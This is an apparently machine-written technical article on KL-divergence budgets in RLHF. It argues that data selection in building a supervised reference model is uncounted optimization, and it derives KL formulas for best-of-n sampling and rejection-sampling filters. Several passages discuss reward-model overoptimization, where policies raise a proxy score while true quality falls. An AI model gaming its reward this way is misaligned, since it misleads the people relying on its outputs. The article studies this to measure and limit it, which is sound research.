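# Optimization already spent in building a supervised fine-tuned reference model

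## The reference model and the KL budget

A reference model is a frozen copy of a language model that developers use as a fixed point of comparison while they train a second copy to score well on some measure of quality. The measure is nearly always imperfect, so enough training against it produces bad responses that score well. Developers therefore limit how far the second copy may drift from the frozen one. They express the drift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, and the amount they allow or observe is the KL budget.

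Developers have usually already trained the frozen reference model on example responses, many of which people or programs chose because they looked good. That selection is also a form of optimization, but the KL budget covers only what happens afterwards.

### From pretraining to the final policy

OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts shows the usual training sequence on a small scale. The blog post *learning to summarize with human feedback* includes a message from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who does flips off bridges and wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The task is to summarize his message in one or two sentences.

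A pretrained model (π0) has learned only to predict the next word in a large body of general text. Given the message, it may summarize it or just continue in the same voice. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to imitate a set of example responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The fine-tuned model produces summaries reliably, and sampling it several times gives several candidates. One might include only the question of whether 28 is too late, while another might also include that the man has never done gymnastics before and lives in San Jose. Human labelers compare candidates in pairs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer and to give any summary a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm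 adjusts the SFT model so that its summaries score higher. The result is the final policy (π), where "policy" is the field's word for a model considered as a rule for producing responses.

The reward model's score is a measurable proxy for what people want. The model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and it can be wrong. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at increasing strengths against one reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better. Then their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were inversely related to human preference. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls. One summary of the gymnastics message that OpenAI published from an overoptimized policy begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

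Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same sequence to general instructions, building their InstructGPT models from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for an SFT set of some 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine responses per prompt for a reward-model set of 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Developers now use many more rounds of training, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they still fine-tune on examples before optimizing against a score.

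### Counting in nats

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same responses. For the final policy and the reference model (πref) it is

KL(π‖πref) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / πref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt. In words: draw responses from the final policy, take the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become than it was under the reference model, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

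Suppose there are only two possible summaries of the gymnastics message, a fuller one and a barer one, and the reference model writes the fuller one 10% of the time. Training raises that to 50%, which makes the fuller summary five times as likely, and ln 5 is 1.61. The barer one falls from 90% to 50%, and ln(0.5/0.9) is −0.59. Averaging these values over the trained policy's responses gives a divergence of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always wrote the fuller summary would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's gives 0.37 nats for the 50% policy. Because the order of the two distributions matters, KL is not a distance in the strict sense, though people in the field often call it one.

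Language models have too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. They sample responses from the policy, add up the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each assign to the tokens (word fragments), and take the difference.

The quantity enters training as a penalty. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖πref),

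where E[r] is the average reward over the policy's own responses and β sets the price of a nat. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same form serves whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. For each prompt the best possible policy has an exact form:

π(y) = πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π\*. Substituting it into the objective turns the whole expression into β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum lies exactly at π = π\*.

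In the two-summary example, suppose the reward model scores the fuller summary one point above the barer one, and β is 0.455. Then exp(1/0.455) is about 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, so the solution is the 50% policy, with a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the reference model. Halving β squares the factor to 81, which raises the fuller summary's share to 90% and the KL divergence to 1.76 nats.

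*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The final policy still favours whatever the reference model favours unless the reward outweighs it, and any response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever the reward. Actual training only approaches this solution. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) estimated the ideal policy for a small model by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, their trained policies still earned noticeably less reward than the ideal at the same KL, though longer training mostly closed the gap.

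Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore set a KL budget and adjusted β to keep the policy near it, raising the penalty when the KL was above the budget and lowering it when the KL was below. The budget was 6 nats for making text more vividly descriptive and 10 nats for making it more cheerful.

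### Why a budget should limit the damage

A reward model is trained on responses that, in the basic set-up, come largely from the reference model or something close to it. Its scores deserve some trust on similar text and much less elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid", and Stiennon and colleagues gave the same reason a year later. Both groups also wanted the penalty to keep the policy's output varied. In the style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

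The definition of KL gives a rough measure of the protection. Suppose the reference model produces some kind of bad response once in a million tries. A budget of 1 nat allows the final policy to produce it at most about 10% of the time, because sorting responses into "bad" and "other" can never increase the divergence between two models. A budget of 10 nats allows up to about 76%. A small budget therefore protects against faults that the reference model almost never shows, while a budget of 10 nats gives rather little protection in the worst case, where the policy uses the whole budget on that one fault. With either budget, the protection depends on how often the reference model shows the fault, and the penalty does little to limit one that appears in a third of its responses.

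The argument also requires that the reward model's errors not be too large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when those errors have light tails, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while achieving no more true value than the reference model. These policies give slightly more probability to a few responses whose rewards are far too high, which adds little KL divergence but can raise the average reward without limit.

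The best-known number for the KL budget comes from *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post OpenAI published in April 2022. The title refers to the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post described KL divergence as the quantity that "measures how much optimization we have done". For example, if someone samples until a response falls in some chosen set, the KL is minus the logarithm of the probability of that set. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. In the sampling example, 10 nats corresponds to a set of responses that turns up once in about 22,000 draws. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL.

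That figure applies to the models and reward models of the time, and OpenAI said then that it hoped to go much further as both improved. The post also warned that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n sampling achieves more with a small KL budget than reinforcement learning does. Six months later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. Researchers still treat KL as a budget. Lambert writes in 2026 that much research goes into how to use a given KL budget, and that most implementations still penalize KL from a reference model.

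### Where the count starts

A KL budget is measured from a reference model, and early work used different kinds. For their summarization tasks, Ziegler and colleagues measured KL from pretrained GPT-2, changed only by a lower sampling temperature that made its output less random. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on a collection of books. This was supervised fine-tuning, but nobody had selected the passages to please a labeler.

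A year later Stiennon and colleagues measured KL from the SFT model instead, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, report that practice almost always anchors to the initial SFT model, and complain that researchers argue about how to penalize drift while taking the choice of reference model as given. Published curves follow the same custom. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as common to compare algorithms at a fixed KL from the initial model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, compares a new algorithm with PPO, the standard one, by the reward each reaches relative to its KL, starting from SFT versions of a small open model. Gao and colleagues measured KL from a model fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations and shifted every reward model's scores so that this model's average was also zero. Such curves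 show what optimization did after SFT but omit the optimization that produced the SFT model.

Some of the optimization spent in building the reference model was already directed at the proxy. InstructGPT is an unusually direct example. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the data, although the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one, because further passes raised both the reward model's score and human ratings. They then chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts, so they used the proxy to select the model from which they would later measure optimization against it. Choosing among a few versions of a model is probably weak selection, but choosing the best of many responses to every prompt and training on them can be considerably stronger.

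Whether a policy stays within its KL budget can depend on which model the divergence is measured from. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reward model overrates a phrase that the pretrained model uses in one response out of a million. Selection of the SFT data raises that rate to one in a hundred, and optimization against the reward model then raises it to every response. The final policy's divergence from the SFT model is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is well within a budget of 10. Its divergence from the pretrained model is at least 13.8 nats, which exceeds the budget.

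We call the KL from the reference model to the final policy the counted optimization, and the selection toward the proxy that went into the reference model the uncounted optimization. We need to know how much uncounted optimization lies between π0 and πref, and when it matters.

The optimization already spent in building the reference model πref is only part of its difference from the pretrained model π0. Lambert gives the example of a pretrained model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, where a fine-tuned model answers "Paris". Learning to answer at all may add many nats of KL, but it involves no choice between better and worse answers. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the score, while a very small change in the right direction can alter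 behaviour a great deal. The KL between π0 and πref therefore does not measure how much selection took place.

Comparing two hypothetical SFT sets built on the same prompts isolates the selection more cleanly. One set holds the first acceptable response written to each prompt, and the other holds the response that raters liked best out of several. Both sets teach a model to answer questions, and the uncounted optimization is whatever the second adds beyond the first.

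Whether this earlier optimization does any harm depends on which errors the raters and the later proxy share. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased toward longer summaries. It preferred an improved summary that was also shorter only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. If a similar reward model had also filtered the SFT data, the reference model would already write long summaries, and that shift would not count against the KL budget. If the filter had rewarded only accuracy, the reference model would be a better starting point.

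## How far best-of-n sampling moves a model's output distribution

When developers select training data for a reference model, they often compare several responses to the same prompt and keep the best. Best-of-n sampling, the simplest version, draws n responses independently from one model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The kept responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary output, even though the model does not change. The KL divergence between the two distributions has a short formula, which makes best-of-n a convenient baseline for measuring other kinds of selection.

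### Deriving the formula

We can rank all of a model's possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, from lowest to highest. Each response's quantile u is the share of the model's output that scores no higher, so a response at u = 0.9 is at the 90th percentile. If we assume for now that every response has a tiny probability and a unique score, the quantile of a single random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

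The best of n draws falls below quantile u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the best draw's quantile, n·u^(n−1). A single draw's quantile has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u. With four draws, the top response becomes four times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median half as likely.

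The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln[n·u^(n−1)] du = ln n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du.

The remaining integral is the winner's average log-quantile, and integration by parts gives −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

As a rough check, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* compares best-of-n to keeping exactly the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL of ln n nats. Best-of-n is a little less strict because all n draws can miss that top slice, which happens 25% of the time with two draws and close to 37% of the time with many. This looser selection reduces the KL by up to one nat.

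| n | KL from the sampled model (nats) | Average quantile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The KL divergence between best-of-n output and the sampled model's own output grows only with the logarithm of n. Sixteen draws give 1.84 nats, and doubling that figure takes about 107 draws. OpenAI therefore considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. Keeping the best of 4 to 64 candidates per prompt moves the data 0.6 to 3.2 nats from the model's own output. This shift is modest compared with OpenAI's figure of about 10 nats for reinforcement learning, but it is not negligible. These figures don't measure how much of the shift a model takes on when developers fine-tune it on the selected candidates.

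### When the formula is too high

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues and later Gao and colleagues, had treated it as exact for several years.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The worse output is selected only if all n draws produce it, so the better one's probability rises from 1/2 to 1 − 1/2^n. With ten draws, the true KL is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The true KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is its value for a policy that always produces the better output, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

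The formula fails here because a response with a probability of one half fills half of the quantile line. The density n·u^(n−1) rises steeply across that half, but the response's probability can change only by a single factor, the density's average there. This averaging can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same bound from the principle that processing two random quantities in the same way cannot make their distributions differ more. Unlike the first proof, this one does not require every response to have a different score.

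Beirami and colleagues also limit the size of the error. If δ is the largest probability that the model gives to any single response, the formula is too high by at most

2n(n−1)δ.

δ is extremely small for long text. Suppose even the likeliest 200-token response gets, on (geometric) average, a 90% probability per token. Its total probability is then 0.9^200, or about 7 in ten billion, and the formula's error is at most 0.000006 nats for n = 64 and 0.0014 nats for n = 1,000. Because the bound grows with the square of n, it reaches about 5 nats for n = 60,000, which guarantees little. But the formula was already loose at around 20 draws when Beirami and colleagues tried Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts with short answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

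Coarse scores have the same effect as short answers, even when the text is long. Suppose the proxy is an automatic checker that only passes or fails a response, and best-of-n picks at random among the ones that pass. The probability of every passing response then rises by the same factor, so the calculation can treat them as a single response. If the sampled model passes 10% of the time, the KL cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for any n. At n = 64 the KL is 2.29 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The formula is a good approximation for long responses scored by a reward model with finely graded scores, but it can be badly off for a pass-or-fail test.

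For cases where the formula is loose, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator. Run best-of-n, look up the probability ε that the sampled model gave to the winner, and compute

(1−ε)^n · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)^n] · ln([1−(1−ε)^n]/ε).

The final estimate is the average of this result over many runs. The quantity (1−ε)^n is the chance that none of the n draws is this response. When n·ε is tiny, the expression reduces to the ordinary formula. When n·ε is large, it approaches ln(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives that response. In the two-output example with ten draws, it gives 0.687 nats, very close to the true value of 0.685.

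The estimator never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL either, and they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. Individual runs can vary a good deal when the best response is rare. In one of their test cases, the best of five outputs appears once in 10,000 draws and the other four are about equally likely. The KL levels off near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, until n is large enough to find the rare output. At n = 1,000 it is about 1.8 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

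### No response becomes more than n times as likely

A KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of something rare changes greatly. Best-of-n sampling can increase a response's probability by at most a factor of n. A response must be among the n draws to be selected, and if the sampled model gives it probability p, the chance of that is at most n·p. This bound holds for any proxy, with or without ties.

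*BOND* (2024), which presents a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, gives the exact probability. For a response y it is

p(y) · P(≤)^(n−1) · Σ [P(<)/P(≤)]^(i−1),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n, P(≤) is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than y, and P(<) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. None of the n terms in the sum exceeds 1, and neither does the factor in front of it, which gives the same limit of n.

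The same reasoning applies to whole classes of output. If a class has probability p under the sampled model, its probability after best-of-n selection is at most 1 − (1−p)^n, which is never more than n·p. If the model commits some fault once in a million responses, the fault appears at most 64 times in a million after best-of-64, even if the proxy gives it the highest score. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the sampled model, and an arbitrary policy with the same divergence could commit the fault in about 27% of its responses.

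Like any KL budget, the limited divergence of best-of-n sampling does little to stop common faults from becoming more common. If a third of the model's responses contain a fault and the proxy always prefers those responses, best-of-4 raises the share to 80%. Best-of-n data is therefore unlikely to teach a model a bizarre behaviour it almost never showed, but it can quickly make a common one nearly universal.

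Mroueh extends the KL result to the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α. At α = 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. Larger values of α put more weight on the responses whose probability grew the most, and as α goes to infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For best-of-n the bound is

ln[n^α / (α(n−1) + 1)] / (α−1).

At n = 64, this gives 3.47 nats for α = 2 and ln 64 ≈ 4.16 nats as α → ∞. For long text and finely graded scores, the largest increase in log-probability exceeds the average increase by less than one nat for any n, a guarantee that has no counterpart in reinforcement learning.

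Reversing the order of the two distributions gives the forward KL, which averages over the sampled model's ordinary responses instead of the winners. Mroueh's bound for it is n − 1 − ln n, which at n = 64 is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, but it can cut that probability almost to zero. A response at the median becomes about 10^17 times rarer under best-of-64. If the proxy underrates concise answers and places them all in the bottom half, a data set of best-of-64 winners will contain essentially none of them. This loss barely affects the usual KL, which averages over the responses that remain.

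### How much reward the KL buys

The table's last column is also the rate at which the best of n draws beats one fresh response from the same model on the proxy's score. All n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the probability that the highest is one of the n draws is n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is also an upper bound, too high by at most (n−1)δ/2. In their two-output example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because identical outputs tie and a tie counts as half a win.

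A high win rate would mean less if another method could do better at the same KL. The best possible policy for a given KL is the exp(r/β) reweighting from the previous section. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this policy raises the average score by σ·√(2·KL), which is 1.67σ at best-of-10's KL of 1.40 nats. The average maximum of ten normal draws is 1.54σ above the mean, so best-of-10 achieves about 92% of the largest possible gain at its KL. Best-of-4 achieves 91% at its own KL.

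Mroueh proves that when the reward's tails under the reference model are no fatter than a normal distribution's, no policy, whatever algorithm produced it, can raise expected reward above the reference model's by more than σ·√(2·KL). Fatter tails can allow larger gains because unusually high scores are easier to reach.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, explain why best-of-n comes so close to the KL-constrained optimum. They study a toy model that picks each of m tokens independently, with a reward that is the sum of the tokens' scores, so only the mix of tokens in a response matters. The chance of drawing an unusual mix is roughly exp(−m·d), where d is the KL divergence per token between that mix and the model's usual one. With exp(m·δ) draws, where δ is a KL budget per token, the samples will almost certainly include the mixes with d below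 δ and none with d above it. Best-of-n therefore selects the best-scoring mix within δ nats per token, which is the same mix the KL-constrained optimum concentrates on. As m grows, the divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero.

Real language models do not choose tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, and a reward model that reads the whole response may not have that form. Both theorems also require the number of draws to grow exponentially with the length of the text. At a twentieth of a nat per token, a 200-token response would need about 22,000 draws, so the theorems are of little use for analyzing the choice of the best of 16 long answers.

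The evidence for ordinary values of n is mostly numerical and supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues tested random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs. For every n up to 1,000, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy with the same budget stayed below 0.01 nats. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when best-of-n exactly matches the optimal KL-penalized policy, for a single-step output with continuous scores. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·u^(n−1), while the optimal policy multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence. These agree only if the reward is a constant plus β(n−1)·ln u. Best-of-n is therefore always the exact optimum for one reward, the log-quantile ln u, when β = 1/(n−1).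 For example, taking the best of 11 responses is equivalent to perfectly optimized KL-penalized training on log-quantiles with β = 0.1.

Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that draws responses until one passes a fixed score threshold. It achieves a lower win rate than best-of-n for the same KL. When the threshold is set so that the KL matches best-of-4's 0.64 nats, the win rate is 74% instead of 80%. But the method takes only 1.9 draws on average, so it can still be the better choice when computing time matters more than KL.

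### The same KL for a good and a bad proxy

These efficiency results all concern the proxy's own score. The formula depends only on n, and the corrections to it depend on how finely the proxy ranks responses, but neither depends on how well the proxy ranks them.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and three reward models with finely graded scores each select the best of 16 responses. The first ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, so the winner is correct 81% of the time. The second assigns scores at random, so the winner is still correct 10% of the time. The third ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one, so the winner is correct about once in 10^16 attempts. In all three cases, the KL is 1.84 nats and the reward model scores the winner higher than a fresh response 94% of the time.

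*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the outcome of best-of-n sampling using two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. As n grows, the selected answer tends to have a higher score, so the outcome depends on which distribution has more probability near the top. A proxy can be accurate on most comparisons and still fail near the top. Suppose it ranks answers perfectly except for one kind of wrong answer, which appears once in 1,000 responses and gets the highest score. That answer is selected 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

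The density-ratio limit puts some bound on such failures. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures how often the proxy and the true reward disagree when they compare pairs of responses, and shows that best-of-n can multiply this error by at most n. With 16 draws, an error of 1% on the reference model's own output could become 16%. Mroueh gives a bound that does not keep growing with n, but it requires the proxy to be within some ε of the true reward on every possible response. The average gains in proxy and true reward then differ by less than 2ε, and by at most 0.95ε for best-of-4. Few reward models could meet that condition, since their worst errors tend to be on unusual text.

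One possible remedy is to favour high scores less strongly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n responses as before, then picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output approaches the KL-optimal policy with β = λ, so further draws don't keep pushing the selection towards more extreme scores.

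Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the KL of this softer method. They first rescale the scores to quantiles between 0 and 1, and then show that the KL is at most

ln[n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−1/λ))].

With 16 draws and λ = 1, the bound is 0.90 nats, about half the figure for ordinary best-of-16. As λ goes to zero, the bound approaches ln n, which is up to one nat looser than the older formula.

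They also bring the proxy's quality into the analysis, through the regret. This is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that selection produces. For ordinary best-of-n the regret is at most

e·(√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2·ln[1 + (C₁−1)/n]).

Here e is the largest difference between the proxy score and the true score of any response. C₁ is one divided by the probability that the sampled model produces the responses the proxy scores highest, and C₂ is the same for the responses with the highest true score. More draws shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first. The bound is useful mainly for showing which quantities affect regret. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1, but if e is 0.1 and the top responses appear once in 100 draws, the first term alone is 2. For long text, where any particular best response is far rarer, the bound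 gives no usable number.

Aminian and colleagues drew up to 256 responses from a small open model, Olmo-2 1B, to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They selected responses with either a strong or a weak reward model, and another language model judged how harmless the chosen responses were. With the strong reward model, more draws made the responses considerably more harmless. With the weak one, harmlessness fell when n was large, and soft selection reduced the decline. These changes were small, with scores ranging only from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with roughly 0.50 to 0.85 for the strong reward model. At 256 draws, the formula for divergence from the reference model gives 4.55 nats with either reward model.

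## Rejection sampling and filters in fine-tuning data

Best-of-n sampling keeps one response per prompt, even when all n are poor. Many developers instead keep only the responses that meet a fixed standard and fine-tune on those, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the usual procedure, according to Lambert, the developer chooses prompts, often reusing those from the first round of SFT, and generates several completions for each. A reward model or a checking program scores the completions, and the developer fine-tunes the starting checkpoint on the best ones. During selection, the developer may also remove duplicates or limit how many completions each prompt contributes.

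*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n. The two need different formulas, and the formula for rejection sampling, which accepts any sample that meets a fixed standard, is simpler.

### The cost of a pass-or-fail test

Let a be the acceptance rate, the share of the sampled model's responses that pass the test. Discarding the failures leaves the passing responses in their old proportions. Their probabilities must again add up to one, so each becomes exactly 1/a times as likely. The logarithm of that density ratio is the same for every remaining response, so its average is

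KL = −ln a.

OpenAI's rule for sampling until a response falls in a chosen set also applies to filtering training data. A filter that keeps half of all responses adds 0.69 nats of optimization, and one that keeps 1% adds 4.61 nats.

A filter that keeps the top 10% of responses produces a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, while best-of-10 produces 1.40. Both can make a response at most ten times as likely, but best-of-10 is less strict because all ten draws can miss the top tenth. Matching the filter's KL divergence takes best-of-26. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) put best-of-64 at ln 64, or about 4.2 nats. That is the value for a filter that passes one response in 64, whereas the formula for best-of-64 gives 3.17.

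Drawing more candidates does not make pass-or-fail selection stricter. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which trains a model to rank recommendations, the SFT model writes eight responses to each prompt. A program checks them in order and keeps the first one that finishes its reasoning, returns a valid list and puts the right item on top. That response is a random draw from the passing ones, however many attempts it took. If the model passes half the time on a prompt, the KL divergence from the SFT model on that prompt is 0.69 nats, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8. The number of attempts mainly affects which prompts get a passing response.

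Keeping the top few responses in a batch falls between best-of-n sampling and a fixed threshold in how far it moves the data from the model's ordinary output. The best two of eight responses are on average 0.83 nats away, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4 and 1.39 for a fixed threshold that passes the top quarter of all responses.

Rejection sampling in the original statistical sense also covers filters that accept some responses only with some probability. To turn samples from a distribution p into samples from a target q, one finds a number M such that q(y)/p(y) never exceeds M, and accepts each sample with probability q(y)/(M·p(y)). The overall acceptance rate is then 1/M. Since q(y)/p(y) is at most M, KL(q‖p) is at most ln M, which equals −ln(acceptance rate). For a pass-or-fail filter, the KL equals this bound exactly.

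These figures describe the training data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on only the correct samples minimizes the cross-entropy between the filtered distribution and the model. Training therefore moves the model toward the filtered distribution, but the model may not reach it.

### Several filters in a row

Recipes usually apply more than one test. If 40% of responses are correct and a quality score then keeps the top quarter of the correct ones, 10% of all responses remain. The acceptance rates multiply, so the nats add, with 0.92 from the first filter and 1.39 from the second for a total of 2.30. The second rate has to be measured on the responses that passed the first test. Repeating the same test therefore adds no nats, and a second test that mostly agrees with the first adds few.

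A filter that accepts responses passing either of two tests applies less optimization than one that requires both. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a quality filter that keeps an example if its reward model score is in the top quartile or if an earlier Llama 3 checkpoint gives it full marks. At least a quarter of the data must pass, so this filter applies at most 1.39 nats of optimization. The two scores often disagreed, so more examples pass and the amount of optimization is lower still.

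Some recipes filter responses first and then rank those that pass. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trains a model to give a verdict together with the source passages behind it. Its filter rejects responses with the wrong verdict, and an automatic score then selects the remaining response whose reasoning best matches the source. If k responses pass, this best-of-k selection adds to the optimization from the filter. For k = 4, it adds 0.64 nats.

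### A worked example

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) includes enough counts for a fuller calculation. In the study, GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others on the same prompt, outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The task is to apply several filters and transformations to a range of integers and report one number, such as the median of what is left, which a program can check exactly.

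The mixed training set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts, graded by how often the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base model solved each one in eight attempts. Chaudhry drew 192 completions per prompt from that model and kept every correct one except exact duplicates. This left 7,961 of the 19,200 completions, or 41.5%, which corresponds to 0.88 nats. Only 595 of the 6,528 completions for hard prompts remained, or 9.1% (2.40 nats), compared with 58% (0.54 nats) for the other 66 prompts.

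Removing duplicates lowers these counts, so the true acceptance rates are somewhat higher and the filtering applied somewhat less optimization. The effect is probably small, since the same model got 42.5% of its samples right on a test set with a similar mix of difficulty.

The pooled figure combines two changes. Easy prompts contribute more examples than hard ones, and within each prompt only the correct responses remain. The chain rule for KL divergence separates them. Write A for the pooled acceptance rate, a(x) for the rate on prompt x, and q(x) for that prompt's share of the remaining data. Filtering multiplies the prompt's share by a(x)/A, so

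−ln A = Σ q(x)·ln[a(x)/A] + Σ q(x)·[−ln a(x)].

The first sum is the shift in prompts and the second is the average shift in responses.

In Chaudhry's mixed set, hard prompts make up 34% of the samples but 7.5% of the training data. If the prompts are split into two groups, hard and the rest, the prompt shift accounts for 0.20 nats and the response shift for 0.68. Acceptance rates also vary within each group, so these figures are a lower bound on the prompt shift and an upper bound on the response shift. If the 33 easy prompts passed at the 72% rate that Chaudhry found on a separate set of 100 easy prompts, the prompt shift is at least 0.23 nats.

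Only the response shift is comparable to a KL budget, which measures how a policy's responses to given prompts have changed. The 0.68 figure for this shift weights easy prompts most heavily because they supply most of the data. Averaging equally over all the prompts that had a correct sample gives at least 1.06 nats, because hard prompts then count as much as easy ones.

A limit on examples per prompt has a similar effect. It evens out the mix of prompts, but a larger share of the data then comes from prompts where correct responses were rare. *ActICL* (2026), which trains models to choose their own worked examples, keeps 4,000 qualifying pairs per model and at most two per query. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) samples solutions to each mathematics problem until it has eight correct ones or has made 24 attempts. Of its 579 problems, 577 reached eight, so nearly every problem could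 contribute equally. Eight successes in at most 24 attempts also implies that selection applied no more than about 1.1 nats of optimization per problem. But the set already excluded any problem that the teacher model had not solved within its first four attempts.

### Prompts with no accepted response

Five of Chaudhry's 100 mixed prompts had no correct completion in 192 attempts, so they dropped out of the training data. Losing them adds only 0.05 nats to the prompt shift. These five prompts have no filtered distribution to compare with the original. The fine-tuned model may still behave differently on them, but only through what it learns from other prompts.

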